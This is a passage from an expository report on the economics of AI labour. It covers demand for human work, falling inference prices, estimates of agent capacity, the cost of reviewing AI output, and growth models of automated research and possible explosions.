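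Imas expects this demand to keep growing because people want what others cannot have, and a desire based on comparison is hard to satisfy. In an experiment by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some randomly chosen participants could not get it. This shows a taste for exclusivity, but the owner of a machine could also satisfy that taste by selling limited editions. Imas answers that AI products feel endlessly reproducible even when only one copy exists.

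Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall. The claim is only that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies.

### How a mild preference could dominate spending

Trammell's 2026 essay for Forethought shows that even a weak taste for human work could in principle give labour nearly all income. It measures how well off people are with the formula

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

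where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work. Machine-made goods alone can bring u up to 10, and human work can add at most 1, so people could live well without it.

In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Labour's share of spending is therefore

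Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K))

The table keeps L at 1, since the number of people does not grow with the number of machines.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more machine-made unit | Value of one more unit of human work | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

People in the last row have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them. They like human work no more than people in the first row do. In general, labour's share rises if each doubling of machine-made goods cuts the value of one more unit by more than half.

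Human work is also a luxury in this example. At the prices in the middle row, someone with a third of the average budget buys none, someone with the average budget spends 52% of it on human work, and someone with ten times the average spends 81%.

Standard growth models leave out this possibility because they treat everything the economy makes as a single "output" that can be either consumed or turned into machines. In such a model, labour keeps a high share of income only if a shortage of workers limits the production of machines as well as concerts, which is unlikely once robots can build robots. But if a model separates the two, machines can multiply without human help while concerts still need musicians. In most models, people also spend the same fraction of their budget on each good however rich they become, which rules out luxuries.

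### Whether buyers pay more for human work

In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by humans. Columbia Business School reports experiments in which people valued human-made art more highly when they saw it alongside art labelled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI. This fits Thompson's prediction about human art, although the school adds that AI may lower the value of art overall.

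People who say they value human work more may not pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story written by GPT-4. They told half of the readers that AI had written it and led the others to believe that it was by the novelist Jason Brown. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story lower, especially for authenticity. But when both groups were asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, their average offers differed by only 0.2 cents. Even among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing, the label made no significant difference to the offers. The readers were already halfway through the story, so the result may not apply to someone choosing a book.

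In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants, including professionals from creative industries, designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI also did the design. Buyers who did not know who had designed a game offered an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's designs. Buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more, and the gap between the two figures is small enough to be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer had no effect either.

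This is good evidence against a general premium for human involvement, but AI wrote the code for every game, so the experiment provides little evidence about handmade goods. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their findings to apply to mid-level creative jobs and are less sure about music or books.

Imas and Graelin Mandel did find a premium when people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was mass-produced, compared with 21% more for an AI-made print. Imas later told Patel that exclusivity made no difference to the AI prints, which does not match the essay. Buyers may care more about who made a unique object than about who designed a game they play for a minute.

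Sales figures are harder to interpret because human and AI products also differ in quality. On CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, AI-made models accounted for one in six uploads but only $1 of every $90 in revenue, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*. The company's chief executive said that buyers preferred human-made models because they were better, an advantage that could disappear as AI improves. Rogelberg also mentions a Stanford study of an online art marketplace where buyers gravitated towards AI images. One of the study's researchers told Stanford's business school that the findings suggest AI images are substitutes for the human work used to train the AI.

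The preference for people seems stronger in health care. Yim, Chung and colleagues, in *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations* (2026), asked 713 adults in Hong Kong to choose between hypothetical consultations that differed in price, accuracy, waiting time and whether a human clinician was involved. Their choices implied that a consultation with AI alone was worth $67 to $158 less to them than one with a human. The options listed accuracy separately, so doubts about AI's diagnoses should not explain the whole gap. Accuracy still influenced the choices most, so patients could come to choose AI if it were sufficiently more accurate.

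In *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China*, 1,034 members of the public likewise preferred seeing a doctor in person when all else was equal. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* reports a similar preference among 201 adults asked about therapy. None of these participants had to pay for what they chose, and Abel and Johnson's readers show that a stated preference can easily disappear when money is involved. Imas told Patel that economists still lack the data to say which jobs are relational.

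### What else people could buy

Trammell does not expect human work to dominate spending. The example assumes that nothing else will stay scarce, but land, natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products will. Any of these could absorb the money people no longer need for ordinary goods. None is close to doing so today, and neither is human performance. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, slightly less than mining, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

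Contests could also absorb a lot of machine output. If both sides in a lawsuit double the number of AI lawyers they use, neither gains an advantage or can safely cut back. As a rough central case, Trammell supposes that doubling everyone's spending on a contest halves the value of each unit, so the contest's share of income stays the same, which alone would keep labour's share from reaching 100%. In a war where the larger army always won, military spending could keep growing until labour's share approached zero. Spending on lawsuits may have a limit, since more legal work eventually stops changing the verdict.

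Human services also take up the customer's time. Trammell illustrates this with a second formula,

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

where L is now the fraction of their time that people spend on human-made experiences and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. With plenty of machines, the term in brackets is close to 1. If N is 0.8, an evening with a human performer is worth more than one with a machine. If N rises to 1.2, people would turn down the human performer even if the ticket were free. This objection is strongest for entertainment. It matters less for a medical diagnosis, which takes up the patient's time whoever delivers it.

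Inventors can also keep people from tiring of machine-made goods. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra income on singers. Today, singers still receive almost none of the world's spending, largely because inventors have created new goods such as cars and smartphones. To include new inventions, Trammell replaces the first part of the original formula with N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where inventors can raise N. If N grows as fast as machine-made goods, so that it always equals K, labour's share falls across the three rows of the table, from 33% to 17% to 9%, instead of rising.

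In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell says this is also why the habits of today's rich are a poor guide. The rich have probably bought more human work than the poor since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they spend almost nothing on performers. The economist Joachim Hubmer similarly found that richer American households spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that new technology has outweighed this and labour's share has fallen. Imas agreed in the interview that labour's share could fall to zero if new machine-made goods appeared fast enough and new human-made ones did not.

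Trammell and Imas also disagreed about people who never feel they have enough capital. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Trammell argued that such people save more than others, so they could end up owning most of the wealth, and robots could do all the work their investments fund. Imas replied that the tycoons of the past eventually built libraries, and that if most people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, returns on investment would fall and the rich would spend more.

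### Many workers or a few stars

Trammell notes that even if labour keeps a large share of income, a few top entertainers could receive most of that share. The typical worker's share would then shrink much as it would under full automation. The number of people that demand for human work could support depends on what customers want from them. If a million people each want two hours of human company, singers in 10,000-seat halls can provide it in 100 concerts, while nurses who see one patient at a time would need two million hours, a year's work for about 1,000 of them.

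Imas therefore considers ballerinas the wrong example and says that workers would only have to make a product feel as if someone had made it for the customer, which does not require Picasso's talent. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But today's customers often have no machine that could do the same job, so we cannot tell from this figure how many would pay for a person once they had a choice.

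Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests that people would find jobs that depend on personal contact through their own relationships, because what they know would no longer set them apart. Imas also warns that the argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for more human services. Poorer countries that make goods for export could lose those sales if rich countries automate production at home.

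## What it costs to run one more AI worker

The five views disagree on four questions: how much a copy costs, whether copied researchers would speed up growth, whether new work will still go to people, and who will receive the income. The cost of a copy is the easiest to measure, although it is hard to tell from AI companies' published prices how much a finished piece of work costs.

### How fast the price is falling

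The price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 13 every year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. Roodman picked a score on a test and looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates since 2023. The five tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Comparing token prices would be misleading, because some models need many more tokens than others to answer the same question.

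GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 a question, according to Roodman and Bye's (2026) report summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They estimate that AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries.

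The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The price initially drops by 66% a quarter, a rate that would cut it 75-fold in a year. Two years later, it drops by 32% a quarter, or about fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computing.

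*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Even at the slowest of these rates, work that costs $10 today would cost $2 in a year.

These are prices, so they include the seller's mark-up, and they may leave out some of the cost. The economist Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, pointed out that investors have let AI companies run large losses, in effect subsidising their customers. Another reader objected that an exam answer is only part of finished work, which also takes retries, checks and a person to sign it off. That reader expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, and nobody has yet measured that price over time the way Roodman measured exam scores.

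### How many copies the hardware could run

By the end of 2027, AI companies could have enough hardware to run between 33 million and 171 million copies of the leading models at once, according to the summaries in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) base the estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, because a shortage of it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They took projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027, worked out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 these could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They counted an agent as one continuous session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

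An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so these copies would work as many hours as roughly 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The total also depends heavily on the choice of model. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

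A year earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI alone had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate and the later figure measure different things.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The chips OpenAI used to run its models | All the AI chips that memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could supply |
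| Starting point | Tokens processed per day | Memory |
| One unit | A person's workday | A session running day and night |
| Estimate | 7 million | 33 million to 171 million |

The earlier calculation started from about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI first converted these into workers by assuming that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gave OpenAI 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so matching a full workday would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. That gave 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The published figure combines the two approaches. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers.

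The same chips can therefore count as 100,000 workers or 80 million, depending on the definition of a worker. The 2025 estimate also covers only the tasks that AI could already do, and the 2026 estimate counts agents' hours without measuring what the agents achieve. Both are better read as measures of computing capacity than as forecasts of how many people AI copies could replace.

Li and Bye's figures also imply an hourly price. They estimate that if a fifth of the hardware did paid work at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of 33 million to 171 million agents, running all year, would work between 58 billion and 300 billion hours. An hour of one agent's work would then cost between $9 and $92, depending on how the two ranges match up. At these prices a leading model is not close to free, though an agent may get through much more than an hour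 of human work in that time.

If prices first fell 13-fold, the same hours would bring in only $200 billion to $400 billion. By comparison, the leading developers' combined revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye therefore warn that there may not be enough demand for so many agents.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

So far, customers have responded to lower prices by using far more AI. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside developers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That rate can't last long, since a year of it would multiply use by 4,096. Anthropic, a rival developer, spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, including both training and inference, between July and September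 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Agents also use many more tokens than people who type questions into a chatbot. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens while people used 1.4 trillion (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Most of the agents' tokens came from processing the same text again, because an agent works in steps and the model processes the record of everything done so far before each one.

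Suppose that every step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the model processes the whole record again each time. The model will have processed 2.55 million tokens in total after 50 steps and 10.1 million after 100. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the processing. Developers can avoid most of the repeated computing by caching earlier results, but the cache takes up memory, which is already the scarcest part of the hardware.

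Customers also switch to better models, which cost more. Claude Fable costs $50 per million tokens of output, ten times as much as the weaker Haiku 4.5, according to the forum post *commodifying thinking*. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The same number of tokens would cost $5 to $50 at Fable's price. A better model may need fewer tokens or succeed more often, but the saving over an engineer could still be smaller than a year earlier.

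Ramp's figures imply that the average price American businesses paid for a token fell by 41% between March and September 2026. At Roodman's rate of 47% a quarter, it would have fallen by 72%. Businesses seem to have spent part of the saving on better models, although a change in the kinds of tokens they bought could also explain some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that much of the recent progress on difficult tests required more expensive models.

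The price per token can fall while the customer's bill rises. If a million tokens cost $10, a chatbot reply of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. If the price then falls to $1 per million and the customer gives an agent a job that takes 5 million tokens, the job costs $5. The customer is paying 500 times as much, although the price per token has fallen by 90%. That may still be a bargain if the job used to take an employee all morning.

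The supply of hardware limits this growth. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. But Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Developers have complained of usage limits and blocked tools, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers still wanted more.

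When chips run short, a new copy can start only if another job stops or waits, so employers have to reserve the best models for the most valuable work. In Restrepo's model, this shortage ties human wages to the price of compute. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not valuable enough to justify the cost of Claude Fable 5.2. Their test of AI models leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, finance and law, where they expect the leading models to matter most.

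### When a copy cannot do the work

Cheap copies are useful only if the model can do the job to an employer's standard. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI. It failed at every task, though he predicted that this would change before the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) followed with a larger test that held AI to the same standards as people. The models had to find the relevant background themselves and use the same sort of tools as the staff.

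In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the graders' criteria on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that no model reached the standard for an employee on any task.

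Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect from a contractor. On other tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These are serious faults in research, and they explain why work can score highly and still be unacceptable to an employer. For example, an article that meets 82% of the criteria but draws the wrong conclusion still has to go back to its author.

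The test covers a small number of tasks at one research organisation, so it provides little evidence about a call centre or an accounts department. The best score rose from 65% to 82% within a month, so the result may soon be out of date. For now, it is still stronger evidence about office work than an exam score, because the graders asked whether they could use the model's output.

Running more copies of a model won't help with a task the model lacks the skill to do. If the model sometimes succeeds at the task, extra copies can help, but how much depends on why it fails.

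The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and web applications, well enough for a paying client. Human judges compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first came out.

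If every attempt at every project had an independent 15.8% chance of success, ten copies would produce at least one acceptable result 82% of the time. But 15.8% is an average over different projects, and copies have the same weights, so they tend to fail at the same ones. The model may nearly always succeed at some projects and never at others, in which case ten copies would achieve little more than one.

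Somebody also has to pick out the good result. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to doubt that they can reliably pick the good result from one another's work. If an employer runs ten copies and asks a person to read all ten results, checking also costs ten times as much.

### The cost of fitting AI into a workplace

Even a capable model needs access to the employer's records, permission to change them, and instructions about how the business works. Someone has to write down what experienced employees know but have never had to explain, and then test the system on real cases. An employer can spread this expense across every copy in the same workplace, but the next employer has different records and habits, so it has to pay again.

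Earlier AI systems could cost more than the wages they saved. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Svanberg and colleagues at MIT, studied tasks that computer vision, AI that interprets images, could take over. In its hypothetical small bakery, five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained model could do the checking, but this would save only about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than the system would cost to build and maintain.

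Svanberg and colleagues repeated this comparison across the American economy and found that automation was worth the cost for only 23% of the wages employers paid for vision tasks AI could do. For the other tasks, most firms were too small, or spent too little time on the task, to recover the cost.

Today's general-purpose models have removed part of this obstacle, since a bakery could now send a photograph to a model someone else has trained. The bakery would still need a camera in the right place and a way to act on the answer. The estimate is therefore out of date as a forecast, but it shows why people can keep doing a task for years after a machine has learned to do it.

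### What an hour of accepted work costs

An employer ultimately cares about the cost of work that is good enough to use. Suppose that an AI worker attempts a job that would take a person an hour. A person then reviews the result and, if it is not good enough, someone does the job again by hand. The average cost is

c + r + (1 − p) × w

where c is the cost of running the AI worker, r is the cost of the review, w is the hourly wage and p is the share of jobs that pass the review.

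This example uses a wage of $60 an hour and a running cost of $5, both within Epoch AI's ranges for debugging. It assumes that a review takes 15 minutes of an equally paid colleague's time, which costs $15. If half of the jobs pass, the average cost is $5 + $15 + (0.5 × $60), or $50. The table shows the cost at other pass rates, and what it would be if the AI worker became ten times cheaper to run.

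| Jobs that pass review | Cost if a run costs $5 | Cost if a run costs $0.50 | Cost of a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $23 | $18.50 | $60 |
| 80% | $32 | $27.50 | $60 |
| 50% | $50 | $45.50 | $60 |
| 15.8% | $70.50 | $66 | $60 |

In the last row, which uses Fable 5's success rate on freelance projects, the employer would do better not to use the AI worker, even though running it costs a twelfth of the wage. Using it saves money only if more than a third of its jobs pass review. A tenfold fall in the running cost would lower that threshold only to about 26%, because the review would still cost $15.

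When half of the jobs pass, making the AI worker ten times cheaper saves $4.50 an hour, while raising the pass rate to 80% saves $18. At these prices, an employer gains much more from a better model than from a cheaper one, which helps explain why companies move to expensive models even as older ones become almost free. The result would be different for work that needs little checking, such as sorting millions of support messages, because the running cost makes up most of the bill.

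The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes that reviewers miss. If one in every hundred jobs that passed review contained an error that cost $2,000 to fix, the average cost of a job that passed would rise by $20. People make such mistakes too, so an employer comparing AI with human workers should count only the difference in this cost.

Reviewing also limits how many copies are worth running. If 33 million agents worked day and night and each finished one job an hour, spending 15 minutes checking each job would take about 35 million full-time reviewers, more than a third of America's knowledge workers. Employers could check only a sample of routine jobs, or let other AI systems do the checking once those systems were reliable enough. Until then, agents running on much of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate could produce work faster than people could approve it.

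The employer must also pay to fit the system into the workplace. Suppose this costs $50,000. If 80% of jobs pass, the employer saves $28 per hour of work and recovers the money after about 1,800 hours, nearly a year's work for one employee. If only half pass, this takes 5,000 hours. A small firm with one such employee would wait two and a half years, by which time it might need to adapt to a different model. A company with a thousand such employees would recover the cost within the first day.

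## Whether copied researchers make growth accelerate

An AI worker that does research, unlike one that answers customers' emails, produces ideas that can make other workers and machines more productive. Some of those ideas may lead to better chips or better AI workers, which could make more research possible. Economists disagree about whether this loop would speed up growth slightly, a great deal or without limit.

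### Why growth has depended on the number of researchers

In Romer's theory, growth comes from ideas because they are non-rival. A manufacturer that doubles its engineers along with its factories and workers more than doubles its output, because its designs also improve.

This seems to imply that growth should speed up as the number of researchers rises. But growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers has risen enormously. Charles Jones explained this in 1995 by assuming that ideas get harder to find. In the notation that Restrepo uses for this kind of model, which economists call semi-endogenous,

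growth rate of Z = R / Z^β

where Z is the level of technology, R is the amount of research and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti take a value from earlier estimates that corresponds to a β of 3. Suppose that 1,000 researchers improve technology by 1% a year. By the time technology is twice as good, another 1% takes 8,000 researchers, because 2³ is 8. If there are still only 1,000, growth has slowed to about 0.13%.

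To keep technology growing at 1% a year, the number of researchers therefore has to grow at 3% a year. A country can do that for decades by moving more people into research, but the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. In the long run, the rate of technological growth depends on how fast the population grows.

### When the number of researchers grows with compute

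If AI can do every part of research, R grows with compute instead. In Restrepo's extension of the model to science, the long-run growth rate of output is

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 40%. The 30% comes from having more compute to produce things with, and the other 10% comes from using all of it better.

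Growth depends on how an economy divides its compute between research and production. It would grow at only 10% if all its compute went into research, and at 30% if all of it went into production. Under Restrepo's formula for the best split, about 24% of compute goes into research in the long run, and a larger share at the start, if people discount the future by 2% a year and value each doubling of their consumption equally.

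Growth of 40% a year would double the economy about every two years, a pace no country has ever sustained. Growth is explosive only if the growth rate itself keeps rising. In this model the number of AI researchers rises by 30% every year, but ideas get harder to find at a matching pace, so growth stays at 40%.

The result depends on compute growing at 30% a year however rich the economy becomes. If companies instead spent a fixed share of total output on chips, at a constant price, compute would grow faster as technology improved. With a β of 3, an eightfold increase in compute doubles the level of technology, so each existing chip would generate enough income to buy twice as many new ones. Compute that had been growing at 30% a year would then grow at 60%, and the rate would keep rising. Restrepo acknowledges that an explosion would need "an exploding amount of compute", but does not model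 how much people would invest in compute.

### Better copies as well as more of them

Copying gives AI workers a source of increasing returns that people lack. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model for all of them to use. Epoch AI worked out how much this adds. Let T be the compute a company uses to train a model and I the compute it uses to run it.

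The derivation starts from two assumptions. One is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. The other is that a company can trade training for inference. It can train a small model for longer, for example, so that each answer takes less computing. Or it can save on training and have the model make several attempts at each problem. If cutting T by a factor of x means that I has to rise by a factor of x^c to produce the same output, then output must be proportional to

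I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though the estimate is very uncertain. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output.

| Value of c | Output when T and I both double | Output when both rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 5.7 times | 316 times |

Epoch AI then imagined an economy in which AI workers make the chips they run on. Half of the chips train models, the other half produce more chips, and none wear out. If c is 1 and the stock of chips starts out growing at 50% a year, the stock in the model reaches 1.9 times its initial size after one year, 6.3 times after two and about 400 times after three, then becomes infinite less than two months later. Infinite output is impossible, so such a result means that growth would keep speeding up until it met some limit that the model leaves out.

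Epoch AI names several limits, including that the calculation assumes stable prices. Four times as much bookkeeping will not earn four times as much if nobody needs the extra work. Training and inference can also be traded against each other only over a few factors of ten. This matters less than it might seem, because a company that doubles both keeps the ratio between them the same and never has to trade one for the other to an extreme.

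The increasing returns eventually end because every piece of work needs some minimum amount of computing. A model needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce an original token, however well its developers train it. Output can therefore grow faster than compute for some number of doublings, but not for ever.

The assumption about trading training for inference is also more convincing for routine work than for research, where extra attempts don't help if the model never produces the right idea.

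### Simulations with weak links

Jones and Tonetti built weak links into a model in which production and research gradually become automated. New ideas improve machines, firms give the better machines more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They call this loop a flywheel. They simulated it first with machines throughout the economy improving at the same rate as in American business since 1950, and then with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

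| | Machines improve as in past business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

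In the slower case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%. Even in the faster case, the explosion takes about 40 years, because people still have to do some essential tasks and productivity in those tasks improves slowly. As Jones writes elsewhere, growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the flywheel in one number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φn/(1−Φ) if it is below 1, where n is the population growth rate. They calculate a Φ of 2.06 for the computer case and 0.95 for the business case. If the population grows at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, though the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate.

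The 19% long-run growth rate is very sensitive to Φ. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 49% if Φ were 0.98. Nobody can measure past automation precisely enough to tell these values apart, particularly when the estimates come from ChatGPT. The forecasts for the next few decades are less sensitive to Φ because the economy is still far from its long-run growth rate.

The projections have also changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* describes an early draft in which output would be 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. According to the blogger Bayesian Investor, the fastest scenario in a later version, "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because they expect automation to happen earlier.

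A more basic limitation is that research in this model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so the model cannot represent AI companies' attempts to automate their own research first. *GATE* (2025), an interactive model on Epoch AI's website, treats hardware and software research separately and lets users change the assumptions about investment, automation and the split between training and inference.

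### How much automation would set off an explosion

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models research in several sectors, where progress in one helps the others. Better chips, for instance, let software researchers run more experiments. A second feedback loop runs through the whole economy, because higher output pays for more research and more AI workers.

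Whether these loops cause an explosion depends on how much each round adds to the next. Suppose that 100 extra AI workers eventually produce enough to pay for another 50. Those 50 pay for 25, and so on, and the total approaches 200 extra workers. If each 100 pays for 90, the total approaches 1,000. If each 100 pays for 100 or more, the total grows without limit.

Using past estimates of the returns to research, Davidson and colleagues found that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Hardware matters most because returns to chip research have diminished much less than returns to other research. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

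The 13% threshold, which would mean an explosion might already be on its way, assumes a σ of 1 between tasks and so rules out weak links. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers, Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter. With a σ below 1, AI workers add less and less as they become plentiful, so the feedback loop weakens. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion, so the two teams mostly disagree about how fast automation will happen, not about how the feedback works.

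Crossing the threshold would not necessarily lead to rapid change either, because just above it, output could take many decades to explode. Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation, again without bottlenecks, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. In that simulation, output explodes within six years. They describe their results as "a statement about possibility". Korinek, one of the four, did the research at the University of Virginia and now works at the Anthropic Institute.

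A narrower version of the argument needs no new chips at all. If better software lets the same chips do twice as much research, software progress could feed on itself. On a fixed stock of chips, R rises in step with Z, so the formula for technology becomes

growth rate of Z = Z^(1−β)

With a β of 3, each doubling of software efficiency cuts its growth rate to a quarter, and the loop soon dies out. With a β of 0.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by 41%. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on whether ideas in AI software get harder to find much more slowly than ideas in general. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But human researchers and the stock of chips were both growing when those data were collected, so it is hard to know what software research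 would achieve if neither grew.

Even if β is below 1, each new generation of AI takes time to train. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that progress would probably stop accelerating once companies could no longer shorten the gap between generations. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. The equations then fit infinitely many generations into two years. If every generation takes at least a month, only five arrive in that time, and later ones arrive at a steady pace of one a month.

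### A thousand copies with the same idea

In all these models, doubling the amount of research doubles the progress it produces. But researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, and economists allow for this by replacing R with R^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make only ten times as much progress. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1, which assumes no duplication.

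Copies of one model are more likely to duplicate each other's work than human scientists are, because the copies share the same weights while scientists differ in training, hunches and blind spots. If 1,000 copies receive the same question, many may propose the same experiment. When Hong tested models on Epoch AI's work, they tended to reuse existing ideas.

A research manager can reduce the overlap by giving copies different instructions or data, and chance affects their answers even when the instructions are identical. Copies can read a shared record of everything the others have tried, which no human laboratory does reliably. Some duplication is useful because independent attempts at the same experiment can expose a mistake, though copies with the same blind spot would be less likely to find it.

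Duplication could affect growth a great deal, most of all when the feedback is close to the threshold. If λ were 0.75 and everything else in Jones and Tonetti's formula stayed the same, Φ in the business case would fall from 0.95 to 0.71, and long-run growth would fall from 19% to about 2.5% a year. In the computer case, Φ would fall from 2.06 to about 1.5, and growth would still explode. In Restrepo's example, technology would improve by 7.5% a year instead of 10%, so output would grow by 37.5% instead of 40%. Nobody has yet measured λ for a large team of AI researchers.

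### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies are the first place to look for evidence of acceleration, since they have the best models and the strongest reason to use them for research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic said in a June 2026 report that its model Claude wrote 80% of its code. The company also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

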